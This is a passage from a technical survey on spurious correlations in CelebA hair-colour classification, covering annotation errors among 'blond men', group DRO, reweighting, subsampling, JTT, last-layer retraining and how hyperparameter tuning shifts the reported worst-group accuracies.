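For 11 of the 12 attributes that Wu and colleagues audited, the less common value had the higher error rate. For baldness, 43% of the "bald" labels were wrong, compared with 0.4% of the "not bald" labels. *MAAD-Face* (2020), for which three people checked CelebA's labels attribute by attribute, found a similar pattern. According to Wu and colleagues, most of the wrong labels found in that check were positive.

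Many of the images labeled as blond men could be mislabeled even if annotators took as much care with rare attributes as with common ones, because a small share of a large group can be a big share of a much smaller one. Suppose annotators wrongly marked 0.5% of the non-blond men in CelebA's test set as blond. There are about 7,535 non-blond men, so 38 of their images would be among the 180 labeled as blond men, or 21% of that group. The same error rate among the 9,767 non-blond women would put 49 images among the 2,480 blond women, or 2%.

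The opposite mistake is very hard to notice. If annotators had labeled 20 blond men as non-blond, the blond group would have lost a tenth of its members, but those images would make up less than 0.3% of the non-blond men and hardly affect that group's accuracy.

Nobody has measured the real labeling error rate among men. The contradictory duplicates suggest that about 1.1% of all Blond_Hair labels are wrong, if mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. If that rate held for non-blond men, 84 of the 180 images would be non-blond men mislabeled as blond. The rate for men is probably lower, because women in CelebA more often have hair light enough to cause doubt, but 0.5% is not an extreme assumption.

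Errors in the Male label can also put women in the group. In the audit, 4.2% of the male labels were wrong. CelebA's test set has 7,715 images with that label, so at this rate about 324 of them would show women. If these women are blond as often as the other women in the test set (20%), about 65 of the 180 "blond men" are women.

There are good reasons to doubt such a high number. If annotators had made mistakes independently at this rate, about 180 pairs of duplicates would have contradictory labels, but Wu and colleagues found 12. Either the annotators made the same mistake on both copies or the audit, which used cropped faces, overestimated the error. Women mislabelled as men may also be less likely to have long blond hair. But even 20 images of blond women mislabelled as men would make standard training look better than it is, because a network that associates blond hair with women would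 probably recognise many of them as blond.

### The ceiling for a perfect model

Wrong hair labels limit the score of a model that judges hair colour perfectly. Let $w$ be the share of the 180 images with a wrong blond label, $a$ the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled men, and $b$ the share of the wrongly labelled men whom it calls blond. The measured accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = (1-w)\,a + w\,b$$

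A perfect model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it scores $1 - w$.

| Non-blond men wrongly marked blond | Wrong images among the 180 | Score of a perfect model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 8 | 96% |
| 0.25% | 19 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 38 | 79% |
| 1% | 75 | 58% |

Group DRO's score of 88.3% doesn't quite rule out the last two rows, because a model can learn the annotators' mistakes if they follow a pattern. With 38 mislabeled images, that score is possible if the model calls at least 44% of those men blond.

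High scores don't prove that the labels are clean. Qwen2-VL, a general model for images and text, matches more than 96% of the blond labels on men, but a model that classifies doubtful hair as blond will also match many mistaken labels. A model can score higher than it would by classifying every image correctly only if it reproduces some of the annotators' mistakes. Nobody knows what score a fully correct model would get, so it is hard to tell whether a rise from 88% to 91% is an improvement.

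Every model is scored against the same wrong labels, so these labels don't invalidate large differences between methods. They matter most for small differences among the top-scoring methods, where the sampling error is already too large to rank them.

### What researchers saw in the misclassified images

Puli and colleagues examined the mistakes of one of their best models to find out why its worst-group accuracy was 89% rather than 100%. They had trained it on a CelebA subset in which all four groups were equally large, so that gender no longer predicted hair colour. Many of the misclassified images showed people with blond hair whom CelebA labels non-blond. The 56 examples they published include a blond man labelled non-blond and a woman without blond hair labelled blond.

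In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) examined the opposite disagreement, where CelebA labelled a person blond and Qwen2-VL answered that they were not. They found that the hair colour in many of these images was ambiguous even to humans, and concluded that the remaining gap between men and women on this task was not particularly meaningful for such a model.

Both inspections confirm that some apparent model errors are labeling errors. Neither gives a count for blond men, and neither could provide an overall label error rate, because the researchers looked only at images where a model and the label disagreed, which excludes images where both were wrong. The researchers also knew the model's answer, which may have influenced their judgement when hair color was unclear.

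Relabelling would settle much of this. Several people could judge the 180 images in an afternoon, without seeing any model's answers, and report scores with and without the doubtful cases. Finding the blond men whom the annotators missed would take longer, because it would mean checking all 7,535 men labelled non-blond. It is feasible, though, since Wu and colleagues relabelled the entire test set by hand for another attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. They added a third value for faces on which the answer isn't visible, and blond hair would need a similar one for hats and black-and-white photographs.

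Software can sometimes shorten the search for wrong labels. Thyagarajan and colleagues ranked CelebA images by how strongly a trained classifier's predictions conflicted with their labels, and found mistakes in 67 of the top 100, compared with 15 of 100 random images. This method is risky for blond men because a standard classifier's prediction differs from the label for more than half of them, so the list of suspected errors would include many men who really are blond.

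## Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO with known groups

Every CelebA training image has a Male label, so each face can be assigned to one of the four groups during training. Reweighting makes each blond man count for more. Subsampling discards most of the other images. Group DRO changes the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

### Reweighting

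Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that depends on its group. The usual weight is the inverse of the group's share of the training set,

$$w_g = \frac{N}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $N$ is the total, 162,770. Programs often get the same effect by sampling: they pick one of the four groups at random, each with the same probability, and then an image from it. The last column of the table shows how often this version draws each image in one epoch, on average.

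| Group | Training images | Share | Weight | Draws per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 7.11 | 1.78 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 117.35 | 29.34 |

A blond man counts about 52 times as much as a non-blond woman, and each group supplies a quarter of the total weight. In the sampling version, a batch of 128 images contains on average 32 blond men instead of one. Sagawa and colleagues used sampling because an earlier comparison had found it more effective than similar methods.

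The weights change which classifier is optimal. If a shade of hair is ten times as common in images labelled blond as in the others, then without the weights, an image with that shade has a 76% chance of a blond label if it shows a woman and 17% if it shows a man. With equal group weights, the chance is 91% for both, so gender no longer helps to predict the label.

For a more ambiguous hair shade, only twice as common in blond images as in non-blond ones, the chance rises from 39% to 67% for a woman and from 4% to 67% for a man. A classifier with a 50% cut-off will now call all these people blond, although CelebA labels most of them non-blond. The method therefore inevitably loses some average accuracy.

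### Subsampling

Subsampling makes the groups the same size by discarding images. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images, so subsampling keeps all of them and a random 1,387 from each other group. That leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 images, or 3.4%. It keeps 6.1% of the blond women, 2.1% of the non-blond men and 1.9% of the non-blond women. Idrissi and colleagues drew this subset once, before training.

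Subsampling is fast, though it seems wasteful to discard 157,222 correctly grouped images when most of them contain information about hair. Across the study's four datasets, the median epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling, 33 with reweighting and 39 with group DRO.

Subsampling also repeats the rare images much less than reweighting does. The best subsampled CelebA model trained for about eight epochs, so it used each image of a blond man about eight times. The best reweighted model trained for about six epochs on the full set and drew each of those images roughly 180 times.

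Idrissi and colleagues suggest that reweighting amounts to subsampling if training stops early, because the model has been trained on only some of the images from the common groups. They put this proportion at 44% for CelebA after three epochs. If an epoch is 162,770 draws, however, their formula gives about 43% of the non-blond women after one epoch, 82% after three and 97% after six. Reweighting only weakly resembles subsampling in the case of their best reweighted model.

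### The group DRO objective

Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group DRO aims directly at the group with the highest loss. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

An equivalent form uses group weights $q_g$ that are never negative and add up to 1:

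$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The loss on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Minimising the worst-group loss therefore minimises the highest loss that any mixture could produce.

A variant in Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, makes the relation to reweighting explicit. It subtracts a penalty when the group weights move away from equality, so that for $G$ groups the inner problem becomes

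$$\max_{q} \left\{ \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) - \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{g} \left(q_g - \frac{1}{G}\right)^2 \right\}$$

With $\eta = 0$ this is group DRO. As $\eta$ grows, the group weights approach $1/G$ and the method turns into ordinary reweighting.

### The algorithm, with numbers

Finding the worst group exactly would require a pass through the whole training set before every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running set of group weights and update it along with the network:

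1. Start with equal group weights, $q_g = 1/4$.
2. Pick a group $g$ at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training image from it.
3. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that image and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ controls how fast the group weights change.
4. Divide all four group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the image, with a step proportional to the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$. Here $\eta_\theta$ is the ordinary learning rate.
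6. Return to step 2.

Real programs process batches instead of single images. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

The table works through three updates with $\eta_q = 0.1$, the value that Idrissi and colleagues used. The probabilities are invented.

| Image drawn | Probability of correct label | Loss | Multiplier | Weight of blond men afterwards | Weight of non-blond men afterwards |
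|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | | | | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Blond man | 0.10 | 2.303 | 1.259 | 0.296 | 0.235 |
| Non-blond man | 0.98 | 0.020 | 1.002 | 0.295 | 0.235 |
| Blond man | 0.20 | 1.609 | 1.175 | 0.330 | 0.224 |

In the first update, the weight for blond men grows from 0.25 to 0.315. The four weights then sum to 1.065, and dividing each by this sum gives 0.296 for blond men and 0.235 for each other group. The factor 0.296 scales the network's update step. The second image has almost no loss, so the group weights hardly change.

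If the loss on blond men stayed at 2.3 and the other losses were close to zero, 15 draws of blond men would raise their weight above 90%. That takes about 60 updates, because the program picks this group a quarter of the time. In practice, their loss falls as the network learns from them, and another group may then have the highest loss and gain weight. The weights settle only when the groups that still carry weight have about the same loss.

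Group DRO starts with equal group weights, which makes it the same as reweighting by sampling, and then adjusts the weights in response to the losses.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's weights. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, so the evidence for them is experimental.

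Whether fixed weights can match group DRO also depends on convexity. In the convex case, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution, though those weights aren't known in advance. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Suppose a network has three possible settings, whose losses on two groups are 0.6 and 0.6, 0 and 1, and 1 and 0. Group DRO picks the first because its highest loss is 0.6 rather than 1. Equal weights favour the other two, which average 0.5 rather than 0.6, and unequal weights make the weighted average of one of them even lower.

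### Why the weights stop mattering

In their first experiment, Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO with the same settings as standard training. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both methods.

The network had again fitted every training image. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on all of them, each loss is about 0.001. Reweighting raises a blond man's loss to about 0.05 relative to a non-blond woman's, which is still small. The group DRO multiplier is $e^{0.0001}$, so the group weights barely change. In the limit, a network with zero loss on every image minimises both the average loss, weighted or not, and the worst-group loss. Each of these objectives then has the same value for a network that uses hair colour as for one that has memorised the blond men.

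Idrissi and colleagues add an argument from linear classifiers. Without a penalty or early stopping, long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Only the images nearest the boundary determine where it lies, and reweighting them doesn't move it. Subsampling can move it by removing some of those images.

A penalty on large weights or a short training run prevents the network from fitting every training image, and the objective then determines which ones it gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also ran group DRO with the thousandfold stronger penalty and with a single epoch. The table gives test accuracy, except in the last column.

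| Training | Average, standard | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group in training, group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 epochs, usual penalty | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 100.0% |
| Strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| One epoch | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 85.1% |

With the strong penalty, group DRO correctly classifies at least 93.4% of the training images in every group. The penalty keeps the network from memorising those images, so most of this accuracy carries over to new faces. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on new faces is 48.9 points higher than standard training's when both use the penalty, and 63.3 points higher when both use early stopping. Neither the penalty nor early stopping improves worst-group accuracy under standard training.

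An ablation by Idrissi and colleagues supports the same explanation. When they allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 12.0 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, saw a similar failure on CelebA when they balanced only the two hair classes. Sampling images of blond people more often, or giving them more weight, helped at first. But over a training run about three times the usual length, worst-group accuracy collapsed to about the level without balancing. They believe the network overfitted the images of blond men, which were repeated during training. Balancing the classes by discarding non-blond images avoided the collapse, and well-chosen early stopping appeared to reduce it.

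### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, a small group tends to do worse on new images than in training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding a term to each group's training loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

With $C = 1$, the addition is 0.027 for blond men and 0.004 for non-blond women. It doesn't depend on the network, so it affects training only through the group weights. The weight on blond men keeps increasing until their training loss is somewhat below that of the other groups, which leaves room for their loss to rise more on new faces.

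On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy fell by 0.1 points. If blond men were the worst group both times, the 1.1-point gain amounts to two more photographs classified correctly, far too few to be significant. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points. Before the adjustment, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 points lower for the largest group.

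### Are the differences between the methods real?

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods directly by searching over penalties and stopping times for each and choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Standard training reached 47.8%, reweighting 83.3% and group DRO 88.9%. Group DRO correctly classified 10 more of the 180 blond men than reweighting did. That difference is significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 20 of these images, and the paper doesn't report how many they disagreed on.

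Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and trained every combination five times. These are their best CelebA results, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Range over the five best settings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 82.8–84.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 83.9–86.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 86.7–87.4% |

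A joint test of the three means found no significant difference. A t-test comparing only reweighting with group DRO, based on the published means and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant on its own but not after correcting for the three possible pairs. Subsampling's mean is 1.3 points from each of the others, which is less than its own standard deviation.

Still, group DRO beat reweighting in both studies, and in the later one even its fifth-best setting beat the best setting of the other methods. Both teams used the same test photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across two independent samples would be. Group DRO is probably a little better than reweighting on these 180 images, but it is unclear whether it beats subsampling.

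Results also vary between laboratories. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO with complete group labels reached 80% on blond men, compared with 45% for standard training. The original comparison reported 88.9% for group DRO, a difference of about 16 images, which is larger than any gap between the three methods within one study. Standard training varies even more, reaching 79.7% in the search by Idrissi and colleagues.

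The choice of method matters more on other data. On MultiNLI, a sentence-pair task, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO scored 77.7%, while reweighting scored 64.8%, below the 66.4% of standard training. They suggest that fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of others. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar lead for group DRO, which scored 78.0% against 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling. They attribute this to the weaker correlation in MultiNLI, which means that a network still needs other features to do well and that complete balancing does more harm than good. CelebA seems to be an easier case, in which simple balancing gives most of the benefit.

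### Who loses when blond men gain

Sagawa and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 94.9% with standard training to 92.9% with either reweighting or group DRO. On CelebA's test set, that two-point drop means about 400 more errors. Group DRO classified 160 blond men correctly, compared with 86 under standard training, so errors on everyone else must have risen by about 470, or more than six for each additional blond man classified correctly.

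The published results don't break these errors down by group, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 88.9% means it misclassified at most 275 of the 2,480 blond women. Hooker and colleagues' standard networks, which had nearly the same average accuracy as Sagawa and colleagues' standard model, misclassified about 470. Group DRO therefore probably improved accuracy for blond women as well.

The extra errors must then be on people without blond hair. Group DRO made about 1,420 errors, at least 1,120 of which were non-blond people misclassified as blond. Hooker and colleagues' networks made about 470 errors of this kind. If the two teams' standard models made similar errors, group DRO more than doubled their number. Most of them are probably on women, whom standard networks already misclassified as blond more often than men.

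Small further gains in worst-group accuracy can reduce average accuracy by much more per point gained. Early stopping gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%, against 86.7% for the strong penalty, but its average accuracy was 1.7 points lower. If blond men were the worst group in both cases, early stopping classified three more of them correctly and made about 340 more errors overall. Choosing between the two models by worst-group accuracy alone would still favour early stopping.

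### Figures from 2026

Recent papers report almost the same worst-group accuracy for group DRO on CelebA as the 2019 paper. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) and *SAGE* (2026) both report 88.9%, with average accuracies of 92.9% and 93.9% respectively. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 89.3 ± 1.3% and an average of 92.6%, compared with 47.7% and 94.9% for standard training.

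These results agree partly because papers copy them from earlier work. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* took its figures from earlier papers, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) states that it took its CelebA result for group DRO from Sagawa and colleagues without retraining. *ProME* (2026) also uses published baselines and describes its main table as "reported rather than controlled comparisons". A new method that beats 88.9% in such a table may do so because of a different network or more hyperparameter tuning.

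*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) varies an exponent on the sampling weights to control how strongly training oversamples rare groups. An exponent of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and the best value for CelebA was about 1.2. If the original weights are inverse frequencies, this raises the ratio of a blond man's weight to a non-blond woman's from 52 to about 114. Much larger exponents made training unstable. The experiment was part of a more complex method, so the best value may differ for plain reweighting.

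Wrong hair labels lower worst-group accuracy much more than a poorly chosen exponent does. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.9% when a random 10% of the training labels were flipped, to 59.5% with 20% flipped and to 54.8% with 30%.

The group sizes suggest why. Flipping 10% of the labels turns about 6,700 non-blond men into apparent blond men and leaves about 1,250 real ones. If the program forms its groups from the flipped labels, 84% of its "blond men" are not blond, and their high losses increase their weight further. CelebA's own labeling errors could have a similar but milder effect. If annotators wrongly marked 0.5% of the non-blond men in the training set as blond, those 334 images would make up 24% of the group. Reweighting would give each one 48 times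 the weight it would get if labeled correctly.

Group DRO also protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups, but blond men in new photographs may look different from those in training. Shen and colleagues tested this with a version of CelebA in which no one in the training and validation sets wears glasses, but all the blond men in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 25.0% for standard training, although its average accuracy was 92.7%. A method that also allows for small changes in the features of each training image had a worst-group accuracy of 72.4 ± 3.0%, and Shen and colleagues' extension of it reached 82.8 ± 3.1%.

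A version of the method that did not allow for such changes still reached 77.0 ± 4.3%, which accounts for most of the gain from 59.2% to 82.8%. This version differs from ordinary group DRO mainly in fitting most of the network to the validation images, so some of the improvement may come from that extra use of group-labelled data. The test group is also small, since few of the 180 blond men are likely to wear glasses.

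*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied group DRO to networks that had already learned a shortcut, using small datasets with very few minority images for training or validation. Methods that first identify what a network bases its decisions on, and then correct it, generally did better than group DRO here.

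## Training without group labels, and how tuning and benchmark choice change the ranking

Group DRO and similar methods need the Male label for all 162,770 training images. Most image collections have no such label, and often nobody knows in advance which attribute will cause problems. Several methods therefore use a classifier's mistakes to identify difficult images. Most of them still need the Male labels for the 19,867 validation images, either to choose settings or to retrain part of the network, so "without group labels" usually means only that the training set has none.

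Training without group labels would save little annotation work on CelebA itself. The hair labels are known, so annotators could find every blond man by labelling the gender of the person in each of the 24,267 blond training images, 15% of the total. CelebA is useful for testing these methods because researchers can use its Male labels to check afterwards what a method has found.

### Just Train Twice

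Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method, JTT for short, with four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but only for a few epochs, $T$.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies. They form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which every image in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other image once.
4. Train a second network on this set.

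The second network minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The first training has to be short because a network that has memorised its training images makes no errors on them. The settings, including $T$ and $\lambda$, are chosen using validation images with group labels.

JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1%, compared with 47.2% for standard training and 88.9% for group DRO. Its average accuracy was lower than standard training's, at 88.0% compared with 95.6%, so it made about 1,500 more errors on the test set.

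Liu and colleagues then used the Male labels to examine the error set. It contained 94.7% of the blond men in the training set, but they made up only 9.4% of the error set. These figures imply that the error set had about 14,000 images, including about 1,300 of blond men. The other published figures imply that roughly 10,600 were of blond women, almost half of the blond women in the training set.

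JTT therefore mostly gives more weight to blond people of either gender. The original training set has 16 blond women for each blond man, and the error set has about eight. Repeating the error set more often, by raising $\lambda$, can't bring the ratio in the second training set below about eight.

If so, balancing the two hair classes might work just as well, and it needs no first network. Idrissi and colleagues drew blond and non-blond images equally often and reached 82.9 ± 2.2%. Discarding non-blond images until the classes were equal gave 79.9 ± 3.3%. In the same study, JTT reached 75.6 ± 7.7%. The spreads are wide, and a joint test found no significant difference on CelebA among the methods that train without group labels.

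Two other methods in the JTT comparison did worse. CVaR DRO trains at each step on the fraction $\alpha$ of images with the highest loss. Its best $\alpha$ on CelebA was 0.852%, the same as the share of blond men, but the selected fraction included only 13% of the blond men, and worst-group accuracy was 64.4%. One likely reason is that the selection keeps changing during training. On Waterbirds, recomputing JTT's error set every ten epochs lowered its score from 86.7% to 77.1%. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to the images the biased network finds hard. It reached 77.2% on CelebA.

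### Retraining only the last layer

A network such as ResNet50 can be split into a feature extractor, which turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a last layer, which combines those numbers into a prediction. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed in 2022 to correct only the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
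2. Freeze the feature extractor.
3. Retrain the last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

DFR needs no group labels for the original training set, but it does need them for the balanced set it trains on. If the balanced set comes from CelebA's validation images, it can have at most 182 images per group, or 728 in total. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) lists DFR's accuracy on CelebA as 88.3 ± 1.1% for the worst group and 91.3% on average.

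This result implies that standard training fails largely because of how the last layer uses the information it receives. The last layer can only recombine existing features, so a standard network must already extract enough information to recognise most blond men. Part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for calling anyone blond, since retraining the last layer changes that too.

Qiu and colleagues developed automatic feature reweighting (AFR) to retrain the last layer without a group-balanced set. They train a standard network on 80% of the training images, freeze its feature extractor, and retrain the last layer on the other 20%. Each of these held-out images gets the weight

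$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out images in the same hair class. With $\gamma = 4$, a blond person whom the network considered blond with probability 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with probability 0.95. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

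Unlike JTT, AFR trains the first network to the end. The network may memorise its training images, but it will still make mistakes on the held-out ones. Compared with standard training, AFR took about 6% longer on average, and JTT took about three times as long.

AFR achieved a worst-group accuracy of 82.0 ± 0.5% on CelebA and an average accuracy of 91.3%. AFR uses validation group labels only to choose $\gamma$, the penalty and the stopping time.

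AFR has the same difficulty with blond women as JTT. The held-out fifth of the training set contains about 277 blond men and 4,576 blond women. At the error rates of Hooker and colleagues' standard networks, the first network would misclassify about 174 of the men and 874 of the women, or five women for each man. Qiu and colleagues found no value of $\gamma$ that came close to balancing the groups. Low values gave blond men too little weight, while high values gave blond women so much that accuracy on another group fell. Retraining the last layer on the same images with weights based on the true group labels reached 86% worst-group accuracy.

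They also trained a small neural network to find the best weights from the first network's predictions and the hair labels, and it could not balance the groups either. This is good evidence that the limit applies to any method that reweights images using only those two inputs. AFR's score on CelebA barely changed with $\gamma$, which suggests that class balancing provides most of its gain too.

Correct-N-Contrast avoids this limit by changing the features as well. It trains a second network to give two images similar features if they have the same hair label but the first network predicted different labels for them, and different features if they have different hair labels but the first network predicted the same label. The method reached 88.8 ± 0.9% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO, but took on average 6.5 times as long as standard training.

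The best method also depends on how many group labels are available. DFR uses them to fit thousands of weights, while AFR uses them to choose a few settings. With about five labelled validation images on Waterbirds, AFR came close to its best score, while DFR did worse than standard training. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labelled images grew.

### Guessing the groups

Other methods try to infer the groups and then train on them as if they were labels. GEORGE clusters the features of a standard network and reached 53.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. ExMap, by Chakraborty and colleagues, clusters heatmaps that show which parts of each image influenced the prediction, and reached 84.4%. Neither method uses group labels, even for validation.

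*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* builds the guessed groups into the classifier itself:

1. Train a network with one output for blond and one for non-blond.
2. Divide the images of each class into an "easy" branch, which the network classified correctly, and a "hard" branch, which it got wrong.
3. Train a separate output for each of the four branches, starting from the features already learned.
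4. Repeat the division if it helps, for at most three rounds of training.

At test time, the branch with the highest output determines the hair colour, so "easy blond" and "hard blond" both count as blond. To decide when to stop dividing, the method groups the validation images by predicted branch and uses the lowest accuracy among these groups in place of worst-group accuracy.

The method reached 86.1 ± 0.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA without group labels in training or validation, the highest in the paper among methods that used none. It averaged 88.4% accuracy overall and made about 2,300 errors on the test set, compared with about 1,400 for group DRO.

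The hard blond branch captured 73.3% of the blond men but may still consist mainly of women. The easy blond branch kept 74.2% of the blond women, and if most of the remaining women went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the men there by about five to one.

The paper's theoretical argument also fits CelebA poorly. It assumes that the first network almost always predicts the spurious attribute, so it mostly misclassifies images that break the correlation. In CelebA, gender matches the hair label in only 55% of the training images, and about three-quarters of JTT's error set was blond women, who fit the correlation. The method may work on CelebA partly because, like JTT, it corrects for the rarity of blond hair in general.

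### When the hair labels are wrong

Methods that learn from errors can treat a mislabelled image as a difficult one. If a tenth of CelebA's training labels were flipped at random, about 16,000 images would be mislabelled, almost 12 times the number of blond men in the training set. A first network that had learned to recognise hair colour would put most of the mislabelled images in the error set, and the second network would train on them repeatedly.

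*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* proposes a method called POTER, which weights images by their similarity to a reference collection instead of by their loss:

1. Take validation images with correct hair and gender labels, and give the rare groups a larger share of the total weight.
2. Use a pretrained network to turn all images into features, and measure the squared distance between each training image and each reference image with the same hair label.
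3. Find the cheapest way to move the weight of the training images onto the reference images, where the cost is weight times squared distance. This is an optimal transport problem.
4. From the solution, read off a number $f_i$ for each training image, which shows how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more weight.
5. Train once in the standard way, with image weights

$$w_i \propto w_i^0\, e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

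Here $w_i^0$ is the starting weight, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. An image whose $f_i$ is lower than another's by $\tau$ gets 2.7 times the weight.

The comparison covers only images with the same hair label, because otherwise non-blond men might get high weights just for resembling the blond men in the reference collection. A dark-haired man wrongly labelled blond could still get a high weight this way, unless the features represent hair colour clearly enough to set him apart. The paper reports that POTER remains robust even when the wrong labels are concentrated in minority groups, where an earlier method designed for label noise loses much of its accuracy.

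POTER also assumes correct validation labels. Researchers can meet this assumption in an experiment by flipping only training labels, but CelebA's own labeling errors appear in both the training and validation sets.

### How tuning changes the ranking

The table compares the CelebA results. The figures come from several papers, which did not all tune their methods in the same way.

| Method | Use of group labels | Worst group | Average |
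|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | Choosing settings | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| CVaR DRO | Choosing settings | 64.4% | 82.5% |
| Learning from Failure | Choosing settings | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| JTT | Choosing settings | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Choosing settings | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| DFR | Retraining the last layer | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Tree of easy and hard branches | None | 86.1% | 88.4% |

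The first row is the least certain, because scores for standard training vary more between papers than scores for most of the methods meant to improve on it:

| Standard training on CelebA | Settings chosen by validation WGA | Worst group |
|---|---|---:|
| Sagawa and colleagues, first experiment | No | 41.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | 47.2% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, after a search | Yes | 47.8% |
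| Idrissi and colleagues | Yes | 79.7% |

Puli and colleagues reported a baseline of 72.8%, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues, who proposed a feature-space meta-learning method in 2026, reported one of 30.6%. A new method's gain would appear 49.1 points larger against the 30.6% baseline than against the 79.7% one.

Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy can't explain the whole difference, because three of the four results in the table used it and two of those are below 50%. Idrissi and colleagues chose from about 3,000 versions of the classifier, given 50 combinations of settings and 60 possible stopping times. Some of these may have been more likely to classify any face as blond, which would raise accuracy on blond men in the same way as a lower threshold. The paper gives no average accuracies for CelebA, so it is unclear how much the improvement lowered accuracy on the other groups.

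JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 33.9 points higher than that of standard training in the paper that introduced JTT, but 4.1 points lower in the study by Idrissi and colleagues.

Without group labels for validation, a researcher would normally choose the settings with the highest average accuracy. When Liu and colleagues did this, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6% for JTT, from 77.2% to 24.4% for Learning from Failure, and from 64.4% to 36.1% for CVaR DRO. All three did worse than standard training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. The settings with the highest average accuracy had weaker penalties and longer training, which let a network memorise the rare images again.

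Idrissi and colleagues measured the same effect on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not). The last column of the table shows the scores minus the published drops. All figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Group labels in training | Settings chosen by WGA | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
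| Standard training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
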